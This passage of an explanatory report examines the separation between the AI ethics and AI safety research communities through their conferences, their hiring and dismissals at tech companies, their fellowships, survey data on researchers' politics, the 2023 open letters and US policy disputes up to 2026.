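| Alignment Forum | A clear account of what goes wrong in training | Whether unequal answers have much to do with alignment |
| General machine learning conference | A new result that holds across many models | Small effects and a sample of only 20 students |

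At FAccT she would have to pick a focus area, which the organisers would use to find her reviewers. If she picked "evaluations", her reviewers would probably check her statistics, and if she picked "experiences and interactions", they would probably care how she recruited the students. She could write a positionality statement explaining how her background may have shaped the research, but she would have to leave it out of the version reviewers see.

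The Alignment Forum would be the quickest venue, but its readers can be particular about relevance. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* reports an early survey in which 34 users gave forecasting research with no special bearing on alignment 2.2 out of five, meaning they wanted to see it only every few months. A post about students with poor English would need to get to the training problem in its first paragraph.

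Publishing at a general machine learning conference would help her career in a computer science department the most, and the reviewers might not care which community she belonged to. They would want a technical contribution, so the interviews would probably go in an appendix.

Her best strategy may be to write two papers, one about the students for FAccT and one about human ratings for a safety or machine learning venue. Each would need its own material, because FAccT rejects submissions that are substantially similar to work under review elsewhere. Neither paper would look mixed, although she would still be a boundary researcher. Venues may therefore sort papers more thoroughly than they sort people, which could be one reason Roytburg and Miller found a much larger share of mixed authors than of mixed papers. Their scoring also made it easier for an author to count as mixed.

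### Venues open to both communities

Three conferences have tried to attract both ethics and safety researchers. AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society, started in 2018 with the backing of two large professional bodies, AAAI and the ACM. Its 2019 proceedings include an audit of commercial face-analysis products by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, and a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that compares AI alignment to writing contracts that cannot cover every situation. Both pairs of researchers would have had good reason to attend, but they may not have gone to each other's talks.

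AIES has had some of FAccT's problems. Young and colleagues cite a review of four years of papers from both conferences, which found that authors tended to discuss ethics in the abstract and neglect actual harms. Barocas and Hildebrandt could find no sponsorship policy at AIES.

SaTML, which began in 2023, brings together technical researchers from AI ethics and AI safety. Its organisers invite work on attacks and defences as well as on privacy, fairness and interpretability, so it could suit both a statistician from AI ethics and a safety researcher who studies backdoors. It has little to offer the people in the two fields who are furthest apart, such as a sociologist who interviews benefit claimants.

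The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, is the most explicit about aiming to bring the two sides together. Bo and colleagues recruited a mix of people there, which shows that several kinds of researcher take part. But an association with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name probably attracts the researchers who are already most open to working with the other side.

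Separate tracks could still keep ethics and safety researchers apart at a shared conference. FAccT's six focus areas don't divide papers this way, because they are organized by method and subject, and none is reserved for safety. A paper on red teaming and one on biased hiring tools could both come under "evaluations" and go to the same reviewers. If the safety topics in the 2027 call attract many submissions, FAccT could mix the two groups more than a conference that gives each group its own session.

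Sharing a venue doesn't guarantee collaboration. Roytburg and Miller's network includes papers from FAccT, AIES and SaTML, but most of its co-authorship links connect researchers in the same group. A conference lasts only a few days, and people who get on well there still need a grant and an employer that will let them work together.

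## Jobs and the hiring market

A job determines what a researcher works on most days for years, so an employer can push her towards one community more strongly than a conference can. Employers have also changed how much they value the "ethics" and "safety" labels. The table roughly shows what a new graduate could expect, based on news reports and researchers' recollections rather than counts of vacancies.

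| Date | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google and Microsoft were hiring fairness researchers | A few posts at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, in a subject most academics thought fringe |
| 2021 | Google promised to expand its teams, but many researchers had stopped trusting it | Companies still gave some researchers freedom to do work with no commercial use |
| 2023 | Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon closed teams | OpenAI opened a new team and promised it a fifth of its computing power |
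| 2026 | Hard to count, because companies had moved many staff into product teams | Many paid fellowships, fierce competition and frequent reorganisations |

### How fairness researchers came to Google

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images, left Microsoft for Google in 2016 to work full-time on bias. In her doctoral thesis at Stanford, Timnit Gebru estimated the income and voting patterns of neighbourhoods from the cars visible in Google Street View. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), this work could have led to a lucrative career in Silicon Valley. Instead she joined a Microsoft group that studied fairness, and in September 2018 she began co-leading Mitchell's Ethical AI team at Google.

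When Gebru changed her research topic, she probably wasn't trying to suit an employer. Her case supports the view that researchers' beliefs came before the money. Reports of racial bias in COMPAS had made her wonder whether biased policing had distorted the crime data in her own research. She had also taken a side before any company paid her to study ethics. After a 2016 conference where she counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees, she wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She was more worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

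Google did influence some smaller choices, which are mild cases of conversion. Managers held up the company's first fairness paper for months while they debated whether to publish on discrimination. For her own first paper there, Mitchell worked on software that detects smiles, partly because smiles have pleasant associations. She still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about gender and race. Her team later chose the name "Model Cards" for its reports on algorithms' strengths and weaknesses because it sounded neutral.

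The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members. Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and Gebru thought many of the team would otherwise never have worked at Google.

### Gebru's dismissal

In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, began writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Mitchell and others. The paper reviewed existing research on large language models, one of which Google was already using in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) lists the paper's four main concerns: the energy and money spent on training, data sets too large to check for bias, the neglect of other kinds of research, and text fluent enough to fool people.

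The dispute took about two weeks:

- In late November, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google researchers' names. Gebru had until the day after Thanksgiving.
- On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. It complained that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually".
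- The next day, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper.
- On 1 December, Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more open. Otherwise she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women, telling them to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them.
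- On 2 December, Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his message and Gebru's email. The table compares the two sides.

| | Google's account | Gebru's account |
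|---|---|---|
| Her departure | She threatened to resign unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted | She offered to negotiate a leaving date, and Google fired her |
| The review | Google required two weeks' notice and got one day | She had told the press and policy staff before writing the paper, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers |
| The paper | It ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased | Managers would not say who objected or discuss the objections |
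| The underlying reason | The paper fell short of Google's standards, and she had made an ultimatum | Racism, sexism and censorship |

Gebru's departure from Google looks more like a dismissal than a resignation. She had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but Google chose an earlier date than she had offered and gave her conduct as a reason.

Dean's complaint about missing research is a weak reason for suppressing the paper. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on smaller models, and the conference's reviewers accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The complaint about notice is stronger, although Dean had known since October that Gebru was writing the paper.

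Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Some people thought the paper threatened products, and others blamed rivalry with Google's other responsible AI teams. One colleague described Gebru's readiness to confront people as "very far outside the norm". None of these explanations involves AI safety researchers.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had led to Gebru's removal. She wrote a script to collect her notes about discrimination from her work email. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. The company told Fortune (2021) that an account had removed thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts.

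Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It told Axios that she had broken its conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since she may have broken a security rule while gathering evidence, and Google may have punished her more harshly because she was a critic.

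Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Google had just put its ethics teams under one senior executive, Marian Croak. The company later required more input from lawyers and product staff on sensitive papers. It also said that hundreds of its employees worked on responsible AI and that it would hire more.

So a young ethics researcher could still get a job at Google but had less reason to expect to be free to publish. Nicholas Carlini, who stayed, complained that company lawyers had played down the problems described in another paper on language models. Some outsiders protested by refusing Google's money. Meredith Whittaker predicted a clearer split between researchers inside and outside the companies. Gebru had job offers but could not imagine returning to industry soon.

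### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Over the next two years, several companies closed teams like the one Gebru and Mitchell had led. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes most of these cuts, and Reuters reported Meta's second cut.

| Company and team | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation (about two dozen people) | Meta closed it in September 2022 and moved most staff to product teams |
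| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Twitter laid off the team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk took over |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (about 30 people in 2020) | Microsoft cut it to about seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023 |
| Amazon, ethical AI at the streaming service Twitch | Amazon laid off the unit in March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Meta broke it up in November 2023 and moved most staff to generative AI |

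Meta's first closure came only a year after a vice president had praised the team, according to Taylor (2022) in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. The Financial Times reported that Google also cut some responsible AI jobs, but Google called the report inaccurate.

The best evidence about motives is a recording of a Microsoft meeting, obtained for Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team in October 2022 that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". He gave this pressure as the reason for moving most of the team elsewhere. The team's final closure was part of 10,000 layoffs across Microsoft, but the company had already moved or removed about three-quarters of the team for a reason other than saving money.

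Politics may also have mattered at Twitter. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the ethics team, told Wired that people mistook such work for a "woke liberal agenda" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

Microsoft said it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, and both Microsoft and Meta said ethics staff could do more inside product teams. They may be right that someone who works alongside engineers prevents more harm than someone who writes papers. But a former member of Microsoft's team said that product designers often did not know how to apply the company's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them. Ethics staff who answer to a product manager also probably have less time and freedom to publish research.

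### Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2023, four months after Microsoft closed its ethics team, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the team whether this meant 20% a year or 5% a year. Half a dozen sources said that the team received far less than promised on either reading, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

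Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded it and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ethics staff at Microsoft had made much the same complaint.

The safety researchers found similar work elsewhere more easily. Leike went to Anthropic, where he built and led an Alignment Science team (苗, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*). Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI on how its models should behave, also joined Anthropic's alignment staff. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left OpenAI for nonprofit work on safety. Gebru, by contrast, had to raise money for DAIR to continue her work outside industry.

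OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, then disbanded it in February 2026 and spread its six members among research and product teams. That month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). By 苗's count, he was the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years.

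Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the merger would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and products. Microsoft and Meta had defended their treatment of ethics staff in similar terms. So companies have broken up both ethics and safety teams, but safety staff had more jobs to move to, at least while Anthropic and well-funded nonprofits were hiring.

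Some people also left their jobs more because of their beliefs than because of resources. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Counting safety workers

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He was no longer at the company for the last four months his estimate covers, and he didn't count people who worked on the safety of existing models. Some members of the superalignment team had moved to similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI.

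Google's and Microsoft's claims of "hundreds" of responsible AI staff may be too high, because they could include lawyers, policy staff and engineers who spend only part of their time on the subject. Five engineers who each spend one day a week on safety do the work of one full-time person, but a company could count them as five.

Comparing the "hundreds" with Kokotajlo's 16 would therefore be weak evidence of which profession was larger. To produce a useful count of the safety workforce, a researcher would have to convert part-time work into full-time posts, use the same definition at every company, and decide whether to include nonprofit staff, doctoral students and people who post unpaid research on forums.

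### The fellowship route into safety

MATS, a fellowship programme that contributed to many safety papers, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Even if MATS had quadrupled its places, an applicant's chance of getting in would have fallen by four-fifths.

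cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists other ways in, including courses, policy placements and fellowships. To appear on the map, a programme must be free or cover participants' costs and take people from outside the usual academic and company routes. Most require neither a doctorate nor a publication in machine learning, and several are for people changing careers. Anthropic also runs a paid research residency, but for established technical leaders.

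A fellowship helps partly because safety employers often hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a team called Dovetail, told Transformer that an unfamiliar applicant was "literally a random person from the internet" and took more work to vet. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, was founded by someone from a leading AI company and has hired former staff of effective altruist funders and recruiters.

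Suppose an employer receives 200 applications and has time to read 20 carefully. It starts with ten from applicants it knows through fellowships. That leaves ten careful readings for the other 190 applicants, so each has about a 5% chance of getting one. An ethics researcher is likely to be among the 190, even if nobody at the organisation has anything against ethics.

MATS's effect on someone's job prospects is harder to estimate, because such a selective programme admits people who might have found safety jobs anyway.

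The ethics community has its own networks and fellowships. In December 2017 Deborah Raji, then a coder at a start-up, was starting to feel that AI was not for her. Gebru spotted her in a conference lobby and invited her to the first Black in AI workshop, where Raji began to think she could work in the field. By 2021 she was a Mozilla fellow, but she had already published influential work by then. Chowdhury became a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center after leaving Twitter, where she had run a team. These fellowships are not obviously equivalent to a programme that trains large groups of beginners, though two cases are too few to show that ethics has no such programme.

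### University posts and pay

Most of the safety professors mentioned so far, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, work in computer science, and a few safety researchers are philosophers. Ethics researchers are spread across more fields: Moritz Hardt was a computer science professor at Berkeley, Bender taught linguistics, and others work in law or sociology. Simonite reported in 2021 that ethics jobs outside big companies were scarcer and paid much less, particularly for people without a computer science doctorate. He attributed this partly to the subject spanning university departments.

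The evidence on how departments view safety researchers comes from personal accounts rather than hiring records. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics used to view them with suspicion, as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students.

Student demand can change what professors work on. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that this demand had pushed some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they explained. The joke describes quite accurately how researchers change fields, although the change may have been small for people who already studied how language models work.

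A mixed publication record could make it harder for a young researcher to get a job. Suppose the researcher who studies unequal answers has published one paper about immigrant students at FAccT and one about human ratings at a machine learning conference. A computer science committee might ask whether the interviews count as computer science. A sociology committee might want journal articles and find none. If each committee shortlists only candidates with two papers in its own field, neither will interview her, even though a specialist with the same number of papers would get an interview.

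A mixed record should be less of a problem for senior researchers, because half of a long record may still be enough. It could even help if a department wants one person to teach both machine learning and its social effects. These are guesses based on how departments divide subjects, and hiring committees' decisions could prove them wrong.

Universities pay less but offer some protection. Bender could speak publicly about the disputed Google paper because she had tenure, but she asked MIT Technology Review not to name her co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

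The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Because the comparison uses student stipends, it overstates the pay gap between professors and company researchers. It also doesn't show whether companies pay safety researchers more than ethics researchers with the same skills.

Pay can also discourage criticism. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the terms. Several of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing shares or jobs, and their anonymity makes their accounts harder to check.

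### Conversion, selection or exit

Employers seem to have sorted researchers mainly by choosing whom to hire. Safety organisations could hire from fellowships that taught AI safety, while from 2022 several large companies removed the teams most likely to hire ethics specialists.

Some accounts also describe researchers changing their views on the job, but most of these are about pressure to be less critical of an employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start, because policy, communications and legal staff looked for anything unflattering. Kokotajlo similarly described a "chilling effect" on publishing about the risks of AGI. Mitchell and Carlini had faced much the same pressure at Google. This pressure could separate company researchers from independent ones, but it doesn't explain why some researchers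 joined ethics and others safety.

The growth of safety hiring may have given ethics researchers a more relevant reason to switch to safety. Goldman notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from using racist language. A researcher interested in biased answers could therefore do much of her work on a safety team. She would have good reason to apply as a safety researcher, even if she had once sent the same work to FAccT.

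People who leave their field are the hardest to track. Gebru, Mitchell and Leike left their employers but stayed in their fields, and they are famous partly for that reason. The people Microsoft and Meta moved into product teams got much less attention, and some may have stopped publishing altogether without losing a job. Researchers could check by tracing the roughly 30 members of Microsoft's 2020 ethics team and the roughly 25 people left on OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024, then comparing how many from each were still publishing in their field two years after their team closed.

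## Politics, open letters and public quarrels

Surveys don't support the popular picture of AI safety researchers as libertarian programmers. AI ethics researchers are popularly seen as left-wing academics, but nobody seems to have surveyed their politics. If both pictures were accurate, politics could have separated the two groups without much help from funders or employers, because many people would rather not work with someone whose politics they dislike.

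### What surveys show

The most direct figures come from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists from other causes. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 people who had published at leading AI venues. That survey, run in May 2024, mostly covered machine consciousness but also covered politics, on a scale that apparently ran from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The table also includes a larger 2024 survey of effective altruists.

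| Group | People surveyed | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, larger survey | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists, AE Studio | about 250 | about 80% | 2 people |
| Alignment researchers, AE Studio | about 125 | about 55% | 4 people |
| AI researchers in general | 582 | about 69% | about 16% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because AE Studio's respondents called themselves progressive or conservative while the AI researchers picked a number. Still, every group leans left, and conservatives are almost absent from the two groups closest to AI safety. Among American effective altruists, people on the left outnumber people on the right by about 37 to one, whereas young Americans who identify with a party favour the Democrats by only about two to one.

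The libertarian part of the picture is slightly more accurate. Only 7.3% of the effective altruists in the larger survey were libertarians, and their share has fallen since the movement's early years. But when AE Studio measured how much people valued liberty as a moral principle, alignment researchers tended to score slightly high and effective altruists slightly low. Even so, about two-thirds of the alignment researchers favoured pausing or slowing AI development, which would be hard to do without restricting what companies may build.

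AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it probably missed safety researchers who avoid both sites. Dreksler and colleagues emailed authors directly, but only 6.2% of those who got the email took part.

Right-leaning effective altruists may also be more likely to leave the movement than left-leaning ones, but the evidence is weak. Of the roughly 79 who placed themselves right of centre in a 2022 survey, about 85% could not be matched to a response in 2024, compared with about 75% of those on the left. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and people who skip a survey may still be in the movement.

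For the ethics community there are only impressions. Michel Justen, who works at a centre for AI journalism, believes that it has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition opposed to AI in its current form. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, calls this coalition "Bluesky AI", after the social network. (Coefficient Giving funds the centre, as Justen discloses.)

Even if nearly all ethics researchers are progressive, political affiliation could explain only part of the separation. Suppose that 95 of every 100 ethics researchers and 55 of every 100 safety researchers are progressive, and that people choose co-authors at random from their own political side. About 54% of co-authorship links among the 150 progressives would join two people from the same research community, as would 82% of links among the other 50 people. The overall figure would be about 61%, compared with 50% if politics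 played no part and the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found.

Political differences within the left may matter more, and none of these surveys measured them well. A liberal who likes markets and gives a tenth of her salary to charity counts as left-wing, and so does a socialist who thinks billionaires' charity is part of the problem. They could vote for the same candidate and still disagree about whether to take Open Philanthropy's money.

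### The letters of 2023

Until 2023, researchers could work for years without saying which side they were on. That year, three groups published statements within ten weeks and invited others to take a position.

| Statement | Main demand | Prominent backers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio |
| Reply to the letter, March | Regulate for transparency, accountability and fair treatment of workers | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell |
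| Extinction statement, May | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio |

The Future of Life Institute, which counted the Musk Foundation among its major donors, published a pause letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that had led to Gebru's dismissal from Google, and Gebru and her co-authors objected within days. Mitchell complained that it was unclear from the letter what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she also said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

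The four authors listed in the table then published a joint reply. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, DAIR summarises their view that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The four were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

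Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

People can only sign a petition or not, even if they agree with some parts and disagree with others. A researcher who studies unequal answers from language models might support its call for watermarks, think companies are releasing models recklessly, and doubt that anyone will build a digital mind. Whether she signs depends on which of these views matters most to her, but her colleagues see only whether her name is on the list.

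Some people might have left the letter unsigned because they thought the danger imaginary, and others because they thought it much worse than the letter suggested. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too weak and wanted to shut everything down. Others may have had a product to launch. Semafor noted that the leaders of the companies with the most to sell, from OpenAI to Microsoft, had not signed either.

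The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, avoided some of these problems by keeping it to one sentence. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. This time the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. They may have found it easier to sign because the statement committed them to nothing in particular, whereas the March letter would have stopped their work. But the sentence was about extinction, the subject on which the two communities differed most, so a fairness researcher who agreed with safety researchers about regulation could not express that agreement by signing.

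A few people supported both kinds of appeal. Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In 2019 he had also signed a letter from researchers that defended Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's audit of face-analysis products and urged Amazon to stop selling its software to the police. His example shows that the positions are compatible, but we can infer little from it about what a doctoral student would risk by signing all three, because Bengio did not need anyone's approval to get a grant or a job.

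Nobody has shown that the letters reduced collaboration, but this could be tested because the signatories' names and Roytburg and Miller's data are public. The test would compare how often signers and non-signers among the mixed authors co-wrote papers with ethics researchers before and after March 2023. If signing put ethics researchers off working with someone, the signers should have lost more of these co-authors than the non-signers did. Papers take months to write, so any effect would appear mostly from 2024 onwards.

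### Quarrels with more than two sides

Journalists and essayists soon described more than two camps. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people worried about the far future, people worried about current harms, and people driven by profit or national security. It warns that the factions' "coded language" makes the debate hard to follow.

A person's view of extinction warnings was a poor guide to their politics. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen attacked the warnings, as ethics researchers did, but from the opposite direction. He wanted companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023). He dismissed worries about bias and hate speech as "niche morality". Yet he also warned that regulation might create a government-approved cartel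 of AI companies, and Raji, one of the best-known researchers on bias, soon made a similar argument about licences.

The word "safety" became political as well. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side defines differently. By then, when a researcher used the word, some listeners guessed whom she agreed with.

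### The Washington fellows

In October 2023, the dispute over donors moved from academic journals to Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, based on documents and interviews, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows.

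Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $15.5 million that year to RAND, a large policy research institute.

The two leading critics in the article came from the ethics side. Raji called the network's concern with speculative harms "almost like a caricature" of reality. She expected this concern to produce a licensing system that only a few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could afford to comply with. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so if it acted on AI only once, a law about distant dangers would use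 up the chance to deal with present ones.

The table sets the main accusations against the replies.

| Accusation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy placed people who shared its fears | Mike Levine, its spokesman, said it took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows |
| The fellowship promoted one view of AI | Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it did not select for belief in long-term risks and that fellows' views varied |
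| The funder's ties to AI companies created a conflict of interest | Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided" |
| Licensing would protect the largest companies | Levine said the rules would burden companies building the most powerful models and spare smaller ones |

The first two replies are only partly convincing. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Its fellowship for doctoral students had similar terms. A funder can truthfully say it imposes no beliefs and still fund few people with other beliefs, if those people seldom apply.

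There was at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from the investment into philanthropy. But the companies disagreed about licensing, which weakens the claim that the network was working for them. Altman had asked Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

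Venkatasubramanian's argument about attention is stronger than the usual complaint that extinction talk distracts the public. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of distraction in ordinary readers, who can worry about many things at once, but Congress passes very few laws about technology. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts could and should study both kinds of risk. That is true, but it doesn't address the difficulty of passing legislation on both.

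The fellows' influence is harder to determine. They numbered about a dozen in a workforce of thousands, and several offices said their fellows worked under supervision or mostly on other subjects. Both critics and supporters thought the network had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Groups with other priorities were starting to respond with their own outreach to Congress. In September 2023, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights.

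The quarrel probably made some opportunities harder to take for researchers between the two communities. A fairness specialist who took a Horizon post could have brought her subject into an influential office, but she would also have joined a programme tied to a network whose influence Raji and Venkatasubramanian were publicly criticising.

### Federal pressure since 2025

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, both communities had an opponent in the White House, but they faced different kinds of pressure.

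Fairness researchers faced the more direct threat. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including many connected with diversity or misinformation. Its fairness programme had made its last awards in 2022, which means many of the programme's projects had probably spent most of their money before the cancellations began. The greater loss may be the projects researchers have not proposed since, because a researcher who sees a colleague lose a grant over the word "equity" will hesitate to use it.

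In July Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models whose developers pursue truth and ideological neutrality, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. The order does not forbid anyone to study bias, but it gives companies that hope to sell to the government a reason to keep their fairness work quiet or describe it as something else.

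In 2025, US officials dropped some of the vocabulary of both AI ethics and AI safety. In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the US AI Safety Institute, gave the institute's outside partners a new agreement. The agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

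Safety researchers remained in the government after the name changed. Justen still lists Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to post prolifically on LessWrong, as the centre's head of safety. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon fits easily under "standards" or "security", whereas measuring whether it treats Black and white applicants alike is close to what the administration was attacking. Britain had made this separation explicit a few months earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

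Critics attacked safety researchers mostly for their motives and donors. David Sacks, an investor advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulations. He also criticised the effective altruist donors behind many safety groups. These attacks could hurt a safety organisation's reputation in Washington, but the critics could not cancel its grants. The funder Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety that year.

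The pressure widened the gap in resources because ethics researchers at universities had relied partly on public money, which the administration controlled, while most safety researchers had not.

The political change in 2025 also gave researchers a reason to present ethics work as safety work. A researcher studying whether models give immigrants worse answers could once have described her project to the government as a study of discrimination. In 2025 she would have done better to call it a test of whether models stay reliable when users write imperfect English. The experiments could be identical, but her abstract would look more like a safety paper's. Comparisons of the two fields' vocabulary are therefore likely to overstate how much the fields converged after 2025.

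### Whether shared opponents brought them closer

The clearest common cause for ethics and safety researchers was a fight over state laws. In the summer of 2025, Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to penalise states that regulated AI. The measure threatened Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, which mattered to ethics researchers, and bills on catastrophic risk in California and New York, which mattered to safety researchers.

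The opposition crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley opposed the measure alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to one. In November, Sacks's side tried again by attaching similar language to a defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters of protest, and the attempt failed. In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

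Justen attributes these alliances to a split among Trump's supporters. The "Tech Right" of Sacks and Andreessen wants faster development and little regulation. The populists around Bannon distrust technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values. By September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) was describing many competing voices instead of two sides. The people pictured with the article included Gebru, Bannon, Sacks, Hinton and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

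Safety advocates have also moved towards some of the long-standing concerns of ethics researchers such as Gebru and Whittaker. Justen writes that after ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject, many safety advocates began to worry about job losses and about companies that gather enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they do.

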